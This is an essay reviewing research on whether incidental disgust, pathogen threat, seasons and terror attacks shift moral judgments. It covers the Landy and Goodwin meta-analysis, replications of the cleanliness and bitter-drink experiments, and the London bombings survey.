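If disgust evolved from the rejection of bad food or as a defense against infection, tastes and smells should be especially good at arousing it. So Landy and Goodwin compared different sources of disgust.

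| Source of disgust | Number of estimates | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste or smell | 8 | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Sight | 35 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| Imagination or memory | 17 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |
| Other, such as hypnosis or sounds | 13 | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.16 |

The result for taste and smell looks like the best remaining evidence for the disgust view, but its eight estimates appear to come from only four experiments. Many studies contributed two estimates, one for purity violations and one for other wrongs. The bitter-drink experiment gave estimates of 1.18 and 1.01, and the fart-spray experiment gave 0.45 and 0.42. The estimates from the other two experiments averaged about zero.

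It is also debatable which studies belong in the group. In one of the experiments by Baron, Royzman and Goodwin, 323 people vividly imagined swallowing something that disgusted them, and they judged slightly less harshly than controls. The list of studies puts this experiment under taste and smell, but the totals add up only if the analysis counted it as imagined disgust. That is defensible, since nobody tasted anything, but with so few studies, one such decision matters a good deal.

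Disgust had about the same average effect on judgments of purity violations (0.10) as on judgments of other wrongs (0.11). This goes against Landy and Goodwin's prediction and the experiments that had found an effect only on purity violations.

The moralization hypothesis had more support than the amplification hypothesis, which is odd because moralization is the bolder claim. In 13 studies, disgusted people judged morally neutral acts more harshly by 0.21 on average (interval 0.05 to 0.37). The average was 0.33 in the six published studies and 0.14 in the seven unpublished ones, which was not significantly different from zero.

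The individual results make this less impressive. Three of the six published estimates were 0.76, 0.81 and 1.10, each from an experiment with at most 63 people, and one of those experiments used the story about Dan and the student council. The other three estimates were 0.08, 0.01 and −0.30. The largest unpublished effect, 0.41, came from an experiment with a bad smell in which the check on whether people felt disgusted seems to have largely failed. If the smell did not disgust them, something else probably made them harsher. Landy and Goodwin call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

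### Disgusted, or just annoyed?

Landy and Goodwin think that even an effect of 0.11 may be too high, because many of the methods used to induce disgust could also provoke moral disapproval. For example, the scene from *Trainspotting* shows a drug addict digging through a filthy public toilet to get his drugs back. Viewers may disapprove of him, and that disapproval may carry over to the next person they judge.

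Participants may also disapprove of the experimenter, as they may have in the filthy desk experiment. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects nearly every experiment of this kind, because researchers deliberately expose people to something nauseating, usually without warning. Pictures of rotting carcasses avoid one problem with the film, because they show nobody misbehaving. Two experiments with such pictures found effects of 0.05 and 0.17.

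For these reasons, Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 a plausible upper bound. Their argument is reasonable, but it is mostly about what could have happened. Participants had the most reason to be annoyed in the three experiments with filthy workspaces, but the effects there were 0.13, 0.47 and −0.22, which do not clearly show that annoyed people judge more harshly. Landy and Goodwin recommend asking participants afterwards whether the experiment irritated them and whom they blamed, which would take almost no effort.

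### Repeating the cleanliness experiments

A meta-analysis can only be as good as the experiments in it, which is why the direct replications matter.

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments in which cleanliness had made people more lenient. They used Schnall's materials, registered their plans and recruited enough students at Michigan State University to have a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the originals.

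When the experiment with words about cleanliness was repeated with 208 students, the difference fell from 0.60 to 0.01. The original difference of 0.85 in the hand-washing experiment also vanished when it was repeated with 126 students. These students reported plenty of disgust at the film, so a weak film can't be the reason. The only notable change in the procedure was that the sink was next to the room where students made their judgments instead of inside it.

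Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan also measured private body consciousness, the trait that had seemed to determine who responds to disgust. It made no significant difference in either experiment. However, students' answers to the scale's items were not very consistent with one another, especially in the first experiment, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest influence.

These replications are weaker evidence about disgust than they may seem. Landy and Goodwin leave out experiments that only make people feel clean, because these change how people see themselves rather than how disgusted they are. Other researchers had reported that feeling clean makes people judge more harshly, because it makes them feel virtuous. But supporters of the disgust view had offered the cleanliness results as further evidence for it, so they can't easily keep counting those results while dismissing the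 failed replications.

### The dispute over ceiling effects

Schnall (2014), in *Clean Data*, objected that the Michigan students had judged too harshly for the experiment to work. In the first replication, students who saw neutral words gave the highest possible rating 38% of the time, compared with 28% in her original study. In the second, the figures were 44% and 28%.

Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. Suppose a student would rate an act 11 if the scale allowed it, and reminders of cleanliness would lower her rating to 10. On a scale that stops at 9, she gives a 9 either way, so the effect doesn't show. Schnall also showed that, in her own data, cleanliness made less difference to the ratings of acts that more people had put at the top of the scale. She concluded that the replications could not be used to judge whether her findings hold up.

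Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan replied in *Hunting for Artifacts* that their ratings had still shown women judging more harshly than men, as in earlier research, by 0.41 in one experiment and 0.69 in the other. A ceiling low enough to hide an effect of 0.60 or 0.85 should have hidden these differences too. The researchers also removed every rating at the top of the scale and still found no effect of cleanliness.

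Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, thought that both sides had used the wrong analysis. Schnall had divided each effect by the average rating. Harshly judged acts have higher average ratings, so the effect on them would look smaller even with no ceiling. When Simonsohn used plain differences, the pattern disappeared. The replicators had thrown out the top ratings, which makes any effect harder to detect, so finding no effect afterwards proves little.

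Simonsohn instead compared the whole distribution of ratings. In the second replication, about 60% of the ratings were between 4 and 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Hand-washing had made the most difference in this range in the original experiment, and a ceiling at 7 can't hide a change from 6 to 5. But in the replication, ratings in this range did not differ between the students who had washed and those who had not. Simonsohn also fitted a Tobit model, which estimates what people would have answered on a scale without a ceiling. The effects were still less than a twentieth of the original size.

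Simonsohn published Schnall's reply that the Tobit model depends on assumptions and that a null result with so many extreme ratings remains inconclusive. Schnall is right about the Tobit model, but the comparison of distributions doesn't need those assumptions.

In *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, Yarkoni pointed out that cleanliness significantly changed the ratings of only one act in Schnall's original word experiment. That act involved a kitten, and 70% of people in the neutral group had given it the highest possible rating. If a ceiling rules out finding an effect, Schnall should not have found this one. Yarkoni also noted that the replications found no effect even for the acts rated furthest from the ceiling.

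Schnall had also suggested that students in the American Midwest might be more conservative than her British students. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan checked this with 736 more Michigan students, who took part online. More of them identified as liberal (43%) than as conservative (28%). Conservatives judged slightly more harshly, but cleanliness had no significant effect overall (d = 0.05), and the students' politics didn't change that.

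The ceiling objection therefore fails as a defense of the original effect sizes, though a much smaller effect could still exist. With 208 people, the first replication had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. Two small student replications elsewhere had found effects of nearly 0.5. Replication Index's *Dr Schnall's R Index* (2014), a blog post that pooled the attempts to repeat the word experiment, put the likely effect between 0 and 0.2. Salvo and colleagues later found an average of zero, which suggests the effect is at the lower end of that range.

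Another proposal is that cleanliness words affect only people who put little effort into their answers. It came from an exploratory analysis of the Michigan data. Of several possible definitions of low effort, the analysis used the one that best fit the cleanliness hypothesis, so it could suggest the idea but not confirm it. Even if the proposal is correct, it doesn't help the disgust view much, because an effect that appears only when people are barely thinking about the question is weak evidence of how they judge when they care about the answer.

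### Repeating the bitter drink

The bitter-drink experiment was an obvious candidate for replication because it had reported one of the largest effects in the literature from an analysis of only 54 people. Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan had also relied on this kind of evidence in their 2015 response to the meta-analysis. According to Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Schnall and colleagues argued that taste is an especially powerful way to arouse disgust, and that disgust has more effect on people who don't see a connection between the drink and their judgments.

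Ghelfi and colleagues combined eleven preregistered replications from the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. People drank a shot of Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water, judged three acts, drank another shot and judged three more. As intended, people rated the bitters far more disgusting than water (5.8 versus 1.4 out of 7).

In the replication, wrongness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 14, so the bitter group was harsher than the water group by roughly 0.12 standard deviations and more lenient than the fruit punch group by roughly 0.05. Statistical tests showed that both effects were probably smaller than 0.30 standard deviations in either direction. In the original experiment, the bitter group was harsher than the water group by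 1.09 standard deviations and harsher than the sweet group by 1.22.

The comparison with fruit punch is the most informative. In one analysis by Ghelfi and colleagues, people who drank something bitter judged significantly more harshly than people who drank water, but people who drank the sweet, pleasant punch were at least as harsh. So disgust probably wasn't what raised the ratings. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavor might be enough.

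Their data also allow a test of the claim about awareness. Among people who had no idea what the experiment was about, the average rating was 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water, a significant difference. Among people who suspected something, the bitter group judged slightly less harshly than the water group. The misattribution account predicts this pattern, and its supporters can fairly cite it.

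Disgust again doesn't explain the difference, however, because unsuspecting people who drank fruit punch gave an average rating of 72.2, almost the same as those who drank the bitters. The drinks also affected who became suspicious, since 61% of the bitter group did but only 39% of the water group. The unsuspecting people in each group may therefore have differed before they drank anything.

Tests also failed to support two other claims about who responds to disgust. The original experiment found the effect mainly in political conservatives. In the replications, conservatives showed no reliable effect, although the comparison included only 142 of them. Ghelfi and colleagues also report that another team led by Johnson (2016) found no evidence that body awareness influences the effect of disgust itself.

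One result does fit the disgust view. People who found their drink more disgusting judged a little more harshly, by about 0.9 points out of 100 for each step on the seven-point disgust scale, even after the researchers controlled for bitterness. But the researchers didn't assign how disgusted each person felt. As with trait disgust sensitivity, people who react strongly to drinks may also react strongly to wrongdoing.

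### A failed replication that didn't test the effect

Some failed replications provide little evidence about whether disgust changes judgments. In Japan, Sato and Sugiura (2014) had 78 students write about either something disgusting or an ordinary class, and then judge a series of acts. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka repeated the experiment online with 498 people in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* (2023). They calculated the original effect as 0.88, but their own two groups' judgments differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for any type of act.

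But the two groups also reported about the same amount of disgust, 3.7 out of 7 among people who had written about vomit and rotten food and 3.9 among those who had written about an ordinary day at home. If the writing task didn't leave people more disgusted, the experiment couldn't show what disgust does to moral judgment. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have paid attention online, and that memories may be a weak source of disgust. Like the original researchers, they also measured disgust only after people had judged all sixteen acts, so it may have faded by then.

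The replications did show that this procedure doesn't reliably produce harsher judgments. That matches the meta-analysis, where imagined and remembered disgust had almost no effect. The table compares the replications with the originals, and positive numbers mean an effect in the direction the original researchers reported.

| Experiment | Original d (participants) | New d (participants) |
|---|---|---|
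| Words about cleanliness | 0.60 (40) | 0.01 (208) |
| The same experiment, online | 0.60 (40) | 0.05 (736) |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | 0.85 (43) | −0.01 (126) |
| Bitter drink compared with water | 1.09 (54, all three drinks) | about 0.12 (1,137, all three drinks) |
| Bitter drink compared with sweet drink | 1.22 (54, all three drinks) | about −0.05 (1,137, all three drinks) |
| Writing about a disgusting memory | 0.88 (78) | between −0.05 and 0.05 (498) |

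### What would settle the question

The large effects that made this research famous are almost certainly wrong, but it is harder to say whether the true effect is zero or tiny. For taste, the comparison with fruit punch suggests that disgust in particular has little or no effect. The effect of smell is less certain because Landy and Goodwin's collection has only three experiments on smells and moral wrongs, with 232 people in total and effects of 0.75, 0.10 and −0.04.

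To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d at the usual 5% level, a study with two equal groups needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. For d = 0.11, n is about 1,300, or 2,600 people in all. Landy and Goodwin give the same figure and suspect that such a study may be impractical. If the effect of smell were really 0.37, about 115 people per group would do.

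Better measurement would also help. In the bitter-drink replications, people's ratings of the six acts were not very consistent with each other. The reliability of their average was only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect measure. Random noise in the ratings shrinks a standardized effect to about 0.71 of its true size (the square root of the reliability), so a true effect of 0.15 would appear as 0.11. This is a reason not to treat 0.11 as a strict upper bound. By a standard formula, asking about 24 similar acts instead of six would raise the reliability to 0.8. Detecting a true effect of 0.15 would then take fewer than 900 people per group instead of about 1,400.

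The study should also address participants' annoyance. Warning people about a disgusting smell gives them less reason to resent it, but it also tells them where their disgust is coming from, which should weaken the effect if misattribution causes it. One solution is to tell everyone, including the controls, that some rooms have an unusual odor and that they can leave at any time. Researchers would then randomly assign people to a faint foul smell, an equally noticeable pleasant one or clean air, and ask at the end what they had smelled and whether it had bothered them.

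With 1,300 people in each room, the study would measure each difference to within about 0.08, which is precise enough to tell 0.37 from 0.11, and usually 0.11 from zero. If the foul smell made people harsher than both clean air and the pleasant smell did, that would be the first solid result for the disgust view, though probably a small one. The study would need 3,900 participants, or about sixty labs the size of the median lab in the bitter-drink project, which tested 65 people.

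## The view that moral values adapt to disease

Mark Schaller, Joshua Tybur, Florian van Leeuwen and other evolutionary psychologists think some shifts in moral concern may be useful. Infections killed a great many of our ancestors, and rules about food, washing, corpses and sex may have helped people avoid them. If so, people who cared more about such rules when disease was common could have survived more often than people whose concern never changed. On this view, a shift in values is a response to circumstances, like sweating in the heat, rather than a malfunction. By contrast, researchers who debate the effects of bad smells and bitter drinks mostly agree that it would be an error if a smell made someone judge a thief more harshly, because the smell has nothing to do with the theft.

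The view mainly concerns the binding foundations. Purity rules can limit contact with germs. Loyalty can keep people away from strangers who carry unfamiliar infections, and respect for authority can lead people to follow protective customs even if they don't know what the customs are for. Care and fairness protect less against disease, so on this view they would change less, or not at all.

### The behavioral immune system

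The immune system reacts only after a germ has entered the body, and fighting an infection uses a lot of energy, usually more than avoiding the germ would. Psychologists call the mechanisms that are supposed to help people avoid germs the behavioral immune system. Atari, Reimer and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogens are linked to human moral systems across time and space*, say these mechanisms detect signs of infection, trigger a psychological response, chiefly disgust, and lead people to keep their distance.

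Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013) worked out the steps in more detail in *Disgust*. People can't see bacteria, so they rely on pathogen cues, such as maggots, the color of rotting fruit or the smell of feces. From these cues they unconsciously estimate how likely an infection is. They then weigh that risk against what they would gain from contact, such as food, sex or helping a relative. Tybur and colleagues suggest that disgust may simply be what the result of this weighing feels like.

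If they are right, the same cue should disgust people more in some situations than in others. They cite an experiment in which people found an unpleasant odor less disgusting when it came from a relative than from a stranger. In another experiment they describe, people who looked at pictures of sneezing or pox-marked faces then produced more interleukin-6, a protein that helps the body fight infection. But those who reported more disgust at the faces produced less of it, so disgust and the immune response may be partly alternative defenses.

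The system can make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a failure to notice a real threat, and a false alarm is a reaction to something harmless. Suppose a woman finds some leftover chicken that smells slightly off, and there is a 5% chance that it has gone bad. Eating bad chicken would cost her 72 hours of illness, while throwing away good chicken would cost her one hour of cooking. The expected costs are:

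- Eating it: 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 hours
- Throwing it away: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 hours

She should throw it away, even though the chicken is fine 19 times out of 20. More generally, let p be the probability of infection, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Avoidance is the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

Here the threshold is 1/73, or about 1.4%. If she were starving, and losing a good meal were as bad for her as 24 hours of illness, the threshold would rise to 24/96, or 25%, and she should eat the chicken.

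Supporters of the view don't regard misplaced disgust as a malfunction, because a system that tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing a few real disease threats should produce it. People are disgusted, for example, by apple juice in a bedpan and by sterilized plastic cockroaches. But this reasoning counts only the consequences for the person who does the avoiding. If people shun a man because of a harmless rash, he suffers most of the harm from their false alarm.

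### Protection from infection, or agreement on whom to condemn

Throwing away chicken isn't a moral judgment, so supporters of the view also have to explain how avoiding germs became connected to condemning people. They have proposed two explanations.

In one version of this view, moral values directly protect people from infection. *Pathogen prevalence predicts human cross-cultural variability in individualism/collectivism* (2008) argues that conformity and a preference for one's own group can slow the spread of disease. Fincher and Thornhill (2012) extend the argument to strong family ties and religiosity in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*. They propose that a psychological adaptation makes people favor their own group when parasites are common and value it less when parasites are rare.

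Tybur and colleagues propose instead that people express moral disgust at an offender to show that they condemn him and to coordinate with others who might do the same. Condemning someone can damage a relationship, and a dispute may escalate if people take different sides, so how strongly people express disgust should depend on whether others are likely to join in and on how close they themselves are to the offender. This explains why people use the language and facial expressions of disgust for lying and stealing, which don't spread disease. It can also explain why people consider some physically disgusting acts wrong, since an act that already repels most people is presumably easier to condemn together.

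The two versions make different predictions about an outbreak. If values protect against infection, people should become stricter as infections rise, particularly about acts that spread disease. If moral disgust coordinates condemnation, more infections alone shouldn't change how people judge the wallet thief, but learning that everyone else condemns him might. The smell of garbage shouldn't matter much either, since it doesn't show what other people think of him.

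### Differences between societies

The oldest evidence for direct protection comes from comparing countries. In *Regional variation in pathogen prevalence predicts endorsement of group-focused moral concerns*, Van Leeuwen, Park and colleagues (2012) found that people in countries that had more infectious disease in the past endorsed the binding foundations more. They found no such association for care and fairness. The pattern held when they controlled for each country's wealth and for respondents' politics, gender, education and age.

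Current disease levels, however, did not predict the binding foundations. If people adjusted their values to the risk around them, present levels should predict those values at least as well as past levels do. The result fits better with slow cultural change, in which a society develops strict norms over generations of disease and keeps them after the disease has gone. It could also mean that some other feature of places with a history of disease, such as weak government, made people rely on their own group.

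A more basic problem is that neighboring countries are not independent data points. They share climates, religions, languages and rulers, so they tend to resemble each other in both disease and values even if neither affects the other. Suppose 34 countries fall into five regions of about seven countries each, and countries in the same region correlate at 0.7 on disease and at 0.7 on values. By a standard formula, they provide about as much evidence as

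34 / (1 + (6.8 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 9

independent countries. An analysis that treats them as 34 will be far too confident.

Atari and colleagues tried to deal with this in their 2022 study, using moral foundations scores for 67 countries and historical records of nine diseases, including malaria, leprosy and tuberculosis. They grouped the 34 countries with complete data by region and controlled for individualism, the strictness of social norms and cultural distance from the United States. Historical disease still predicted authority and purity and, less strongly, loyalty. Some supporters think disease itself makes cultures stricter and less individualistic. If so, these controls would have removed part of a real effect, which makes the remaining association notable.

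Still, grouping by region is a crude correction. Serbia and Slovenia belonged to the same state until 1991, but the analysis treats them as no more closely related than Spain and Finland. Atari and colleagues themselves warn that correlations between countries are not a good way to test psychological processes, citing work by Bromham and colleagues.

They also compared 2,834 American counties, using a statistical model that accounted for similarities between neighboring counties. Counties with higher death rates from infectious disease scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Scores on these values were 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the death rate, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for each standard deviation increase in conservative voting. Care and fairness showed no clear association with disease.

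These data come from one country and roughly the same period, which avoids some of the problems with comparing nations. But infections kill more people in older or poorer counties, and the model controlled for voting and state, not for age or income. The county scores were also partly estimated from residents' demographics, because many counties had few respondents. So the association could reflect differences in who lives in each county more than the effects of disease. *Moral concerns across the United States* (van Leeuwen, Koenig and colleagues, 2014), an earlier comparison of states, concluded that none of the theories it tested, including the one about pathogens, explained the differences well.

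### Changes with the seasons

Seasons offer a faster test, since a country's religion and institutions hardly change between March and June. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analyzed questionnaires that 232,975 Americans completed on a public website from 2011 to 2020. In two years of exploratory data, average endorsement of the binding foundations peaked in March and September and was lowest in June and December. They then registered a prediction that the other eight years would follow the curve

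y = sin(4πx/52)

where x is the week, numbered so that the two yearly peaks fall at the right times. The binding foundations followed it in seven of the eight years, all but 2019. Care and fairness showed no consistent cycle.

The seasonal curve explains about 14% of the variation in weekly averages but less than 1% of the variation in individual scores (a correlation of 0.08), because averaging over hundreds of respondents removes most of the differences between people. If respondents were spread evenly over the year, the gap between the curve's peak and low point would be 0.08 × 2√2, or about 0.23 standard deviations of individual scores. A random person who answered in March would then score higher than a random person who answered in June about 56% of the time.

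Different people answered each week, so the cycle may partly reflect who visited the website. Hohm and colleagues checked this with 24,199 responses from 2021 and 2022. More women took part in spring, and more older and wealthier people in summer and winter. The cycle was not statistically significant (p = .14) before the researchers controlled for these differences, politics and religiosity, but it was stronger afterwards (p = .01). This makes a simple sampling explanation less likely, but others remain possible. For instance, March and September fall within university terms, and students who answer for a class may differ from people who find the website themselves.

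The researchers suspected that anxiety caused the cycle, because earlier work had linked the binding foundations to threat. Anxiety reported by 90,431 people rose and fell at about the same times of year as support for the binding foundations, and so did internet searches for words related to anxiety. Reported anxiety statistically accounted for about a tenth of the cycle in moral values, and the searches for about a fifth. Depression and stress did not predict the binding foundations in the same way. Most of the cycle remains unexplained, and the data can't show that anxiety caused even the part it accounts for.

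The timing fits poorly with the claim that infection drives the change. Flu in the United States usually peaks in winter, but Americans endorsed the binding foundations least in December. Hohm and colleagues suggest that warm weather may ease anxiety in summer and that holidays may do so in winter. This is plausible, but it would mean that the cycle follows people's anxiety rather than the amount of disease.

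A similar cycle appeared in Canada and, more weakly, in Australia. The Australian data can't separate the effect of the seasons from that of the calendar. Australia's seasons are reversed, but a cycle that repeats every six months looks the same after a six-month shift.

The twice-yearly cycle did not appear among the 16,825 people who answered in the United Kingdom, where endorsement fell in summer but not in winter. This is closer to what we would expect if people were responding to winter infections, but it's hard to count the British pattern as evidence for that explanation while ignoring the much larger American sample. Hohm and colleagues mention different winter customs as one possible reason for the difference between the countries. The British also have Christmas holidays, so that explanation needs more detail.

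### Differences between people

Donner and colleagues found a correlation of .23 between trait disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation, but its strength depended on the type of disgust and the kind of moral concern. Sexual disgust, for example, was more strongly associated with moral judgment.

*Disgust sensitivity is primarily associated with purity-based moral judgments* reports five studies with 1,104 people. Disgust sensitivity correlated at .40 with condemnation of purity violations, and less with condemnation of any other kind of violation. Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues (2019) also found a link with purity in a preregistered study of 632 people, *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews the continuing disagreement over whether disgust is tied to purity in particular.

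The type of disgust matters most for the view that values protect against infection. *Disgust Sensitivity Relates to Moral Foundations Independent of Political Ideology* (Van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues, 2017) combined data from 2,478 people in several countries. The questionnaires distinguished disgust at infectious substances (pathogen disgust), at sexual acts and at moral violations. The table shows how many standard deviations each moral foundation score rises for every standard deviation of one type of disgust, when the person's sex, politics and other two types of disgust stay the same.

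| Foundation | Pathogen disgust | Sexual disgust | Moral disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Fairness | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Authority | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Purity | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The pathogen disgust column shows the pattern the view predicts, with associations for the binding foundations and almost none for care and fairness. But these associations are small, and pathogen disgust is much less strongly associated with purity than sexual disgust is. The moral disgust column is the least informative, because people who say that wrongdoing disgusts them are already reporting something about their moral judgments.

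In *Pathogens or Promiscuity?* (2023), Donner, Chagas-Bastos and colleagues tested the pathogen explanation more directly, using ten samples with a total of 2,718 people from Australia, the United States and Brazil. Once they removed the overlap between pathogen disgust and sexual disgust, only sexual disgust was positively associated with the binding foundations. They concluded that people may value these foundations for discouraging promiscuity rather than for preventing infection.

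Sex can also spread disease, so the two explanations overlap, but in Tybur's theory sexual disgust evolved mainly to steer people away from unsuitable partners. A person who wants a faithful partner may also benefit from rules that discourage everyone else from casual sex, whether or not anyone is ill. Part of the association may come from the questionnaire, since its purity items ask about chastity as well as disgusting acts. In any case, these results are a serious problem for the claim that binding values are mainly a defense against germs.

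### Why a trait can matter when a smell does not

Landy and Goodwin's estimate for incidental disgust, a d of 0.11, is equivalent to a correlation of about .055. The correlation for trait disgust sensitivity is about four times as large. Similarly, in a single experiment by Olatunji and colleagues, participants who were more easily disgusted judged purity offenses more harshly (r = .31), but putting a hand in imitation vomit made no significant difference to how severely participants judged.

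Salvo and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.40 of disgust on moral judgment, but 49 of their 101 studies were correlational, so we can't use the average to predict what would happen if researchers disgusted someone. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Landy and Goodwin, although it seems to. Being easily disgusted could be associated with harsh moral judgments in at least three ways, even if a passing feeling of disgust has almost no effect on them.

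One possible explanation for the correlation between disgust and harsh moral judgment is reverse causation, in which judging harshly makes people feel disgust more often. If this is right, changes in people's moral views should come before changes in their disgust, and disgusting them in a laboratory should not change their views.

Political ideology might also explain the associations by influencing both disgust sensitivity and moral values, but when van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues controlled for it, the associations barely changed. The largest drop was from 0.15 to 0.10, for sexual disgust and authority. A general tendency to react strongly is a more plausible explanation. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments, and disgust sensitivity predicted judgments that had nothing to do with morality. If some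 people give more extreme ratings of everything, a correlation between two of their ratings doesn't tell us much about disgust. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict that sexual disgust would correlate so much more strongly with purity than with fairness.

The remaining explanation is slow learning through repeated disgust, which may also have helped turn smoking into a moral issue. Easily disgusted people would have more of these experiences over the years. Tybur and Lieberman note that people can learn to treat something as infectious by associating it with other pathogen cues or by watching others react with disgust. Suppose each experience lastingly raises a person's condemnation of an act by 0.005 standard deviations. Someone with 50 more experiences than average would then condemn the act 0.25 standard deviations more strongly. An experiment with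 a single experience would need about 630,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

If the slow-learning explanation is right, people who were more sensitive to disgust as children should later be more condemning, mainly of acts that they often met with disgust. Repeatedly pairing disgust with one act should also change judgments of that act, while a smell in the room should not. Of the three explanations, this one fits best with the view that values adapt to disease, because it describes a way for people to adjust to the infections around them. But the numbers in the example are invented, and correlations measured at one time can't show whether anyone learns this way.

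### How to tell adaptation from coincidence

Comparisons between countries, seasons and people all have the same gap. They show that different people hold different values, not that anyone's values changed because of disease. Researchers could fill it by asking the same people to judge the same acts every month, in places where infections rise and fall at different times. They could then estimate

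R = a + m + bI + e

where R is a person's rating in a given month, a is how harshly that person usually judges, and m is whatever affects everyone that month, such as the season or national news. I is the local infection rate and e is random error. If values follow infection risk, b should be positive. Because a absorbs lasting differences between people, religion, wealth and a steady disgust sensitivity could no longer produce the association by themselves. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to try something close to this.

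The choice of acts is just as important. If b were equally large for coughing on someone's food and for keeping the money from a found wallet, a general bad mood or anxiety would be a better explanation than protection from infection. But if people judged only the coughing more harshly, that wouldn't prove a behavioral immune system was responsible. Coughing on food really is more dangerous during an epidemic, so anyone who cares about harm has a good reason to condemn it more.

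The best test would therefore include acts that have pathogen cues but carry no risk, such as serving guests apple juice from a sterile bedpan. Someone who judges only by harm should feel the same about the juice whatever the local infection rate, while someone influenced by a disease-avoidance system that errs toward false alarms should become stricter about it when infections rise, even if she knows the bedpan is clean.

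## Whether terror attacks and reminders of danger change moral values

Incidental disgust has very little effect on moral judgment in the laboratory, but nobody in those experiments was in danger. People may be frightened for weeks after a bombing, whereas a participant who dislikes a smell can leave in ten minutes. Those who think disgust changes moral judgment can therefore reply that the experiments Landy and Goodwin averaged were too mild, and that stronger feelings would change judgments much more.

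The three views lead to different predictions about an attack. If feelings drive moral judgment, fear and anger should change how people judge unrelated cases, even that of the wallet thief. If people judge mainly by harm, intention and norms, they should change their minds only where they learned something from the attack, such as how dangerous extremists are. If values adapt to circumstances, danger from outsiders should make people care more about loyalty and authority, because a group under attack gains from sticking together and following its leaders. It should not make them care more about purity, because a bomb carries no germs.

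### The London bombings

On July 7, 2005, four men bombed the London Underground and a bus, killing 52 people and injuring 770. A survey company had interviewed a nationally representative British sample about six weeks before the attack, and it interviewed a new sample about a month after. *Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compared the two samples, 2,031 people in total. The company interviewed people face to face and did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

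Moral foundations theory was a year old in 2005, and its questionnaire did not exist yet. The researchers used a single statement as a proxy for each of four foundations and had none for purity. They measured prejudice with two statements about Muslims and two about immigrants. The table shows how much the average answers changed.

| Measure | What respondents rated | Change on the left | Change on the right |
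|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (1 to 5) | "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Fairness (1 to 5) | "There should be equality for all groups in Britain" | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| Authority (1 to 6) | People should always follow rules, even when nobody is watching | not significant | not significant |
| Care (1 to 6) | Everyone should be treated justly, and the weak need protection | not significant | not significant |
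| Prejudice against Muslims (1 to 5) | More Muslims would cost Britain its identity; British Muslims are more loyal to Muslims abroad | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Prejudice against immigrants (1 to 5) | Government spends too much on immigrants; immigrants raise crime | +0.22 | +0.03 |

The last two columns give values from a fitted line for people at about 2.1 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 (definitely left) to 6 (definitely right). The analysis excluded Muslim respondents. Before the bombings, people on the right expressed more loyalty to Britain and less support for equality than people on the left. A month afterwards, the two sides no longer differed detectably on either statement, because people on the left had moved towards the views of those on the right.

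The standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, so loyalty on the left rose by a d of about 0.24. A randomly chosen left-wing person interviewed after the attack would express more loyalty than one interviewed before it about 57% of the time. The shift was half as large, about 0.12, for someone in the middle of the political scale. Although the cause was a mass murder in the capital, that is close to Landy and Goodwin's estimate of 0.11 for incidental disgust.

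### Loyal to Britain, or in favor of loyalty?

These answers may not measure moral values. Someone can feel more loyal to Britain after an attack without thinking that betraying a friend is any worse than before. The fairness statement mentions "all groups in Britain", which may bring Muslims to mind after a bombing by Islamist extremists, and a person who now distrusts Muslims may agree less for that reason.

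The care statement begins with wanting everyone to be treated justly, even strangers, which is at least as much about fairness as about care. If people had come to value fairness less in general, agreement with this statement should have fallen too, but it didn't change significantly. So people on the left may have become less willing to extend equality to particular groups while caring about justice as much as before.

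Endorsement of authority didn't rise either, although Van de Vyver and colleagues had predicted that it would. This counts against the idea that danger strengthens the binding foundations together. But they measured authority with one statement about following rules when nobody is watching, which is a poor measure of respect for leaders.

The surveys also sampled different people before and after the bombing, so they show a change in British opinion overall but can't show whether any individual's views changed. London won the right to host the 2012 Olympics between the surveys, the day before the bombing. That could also have made people feel more loyal to Britain, though it is harder to see why it would reduce support for equality.

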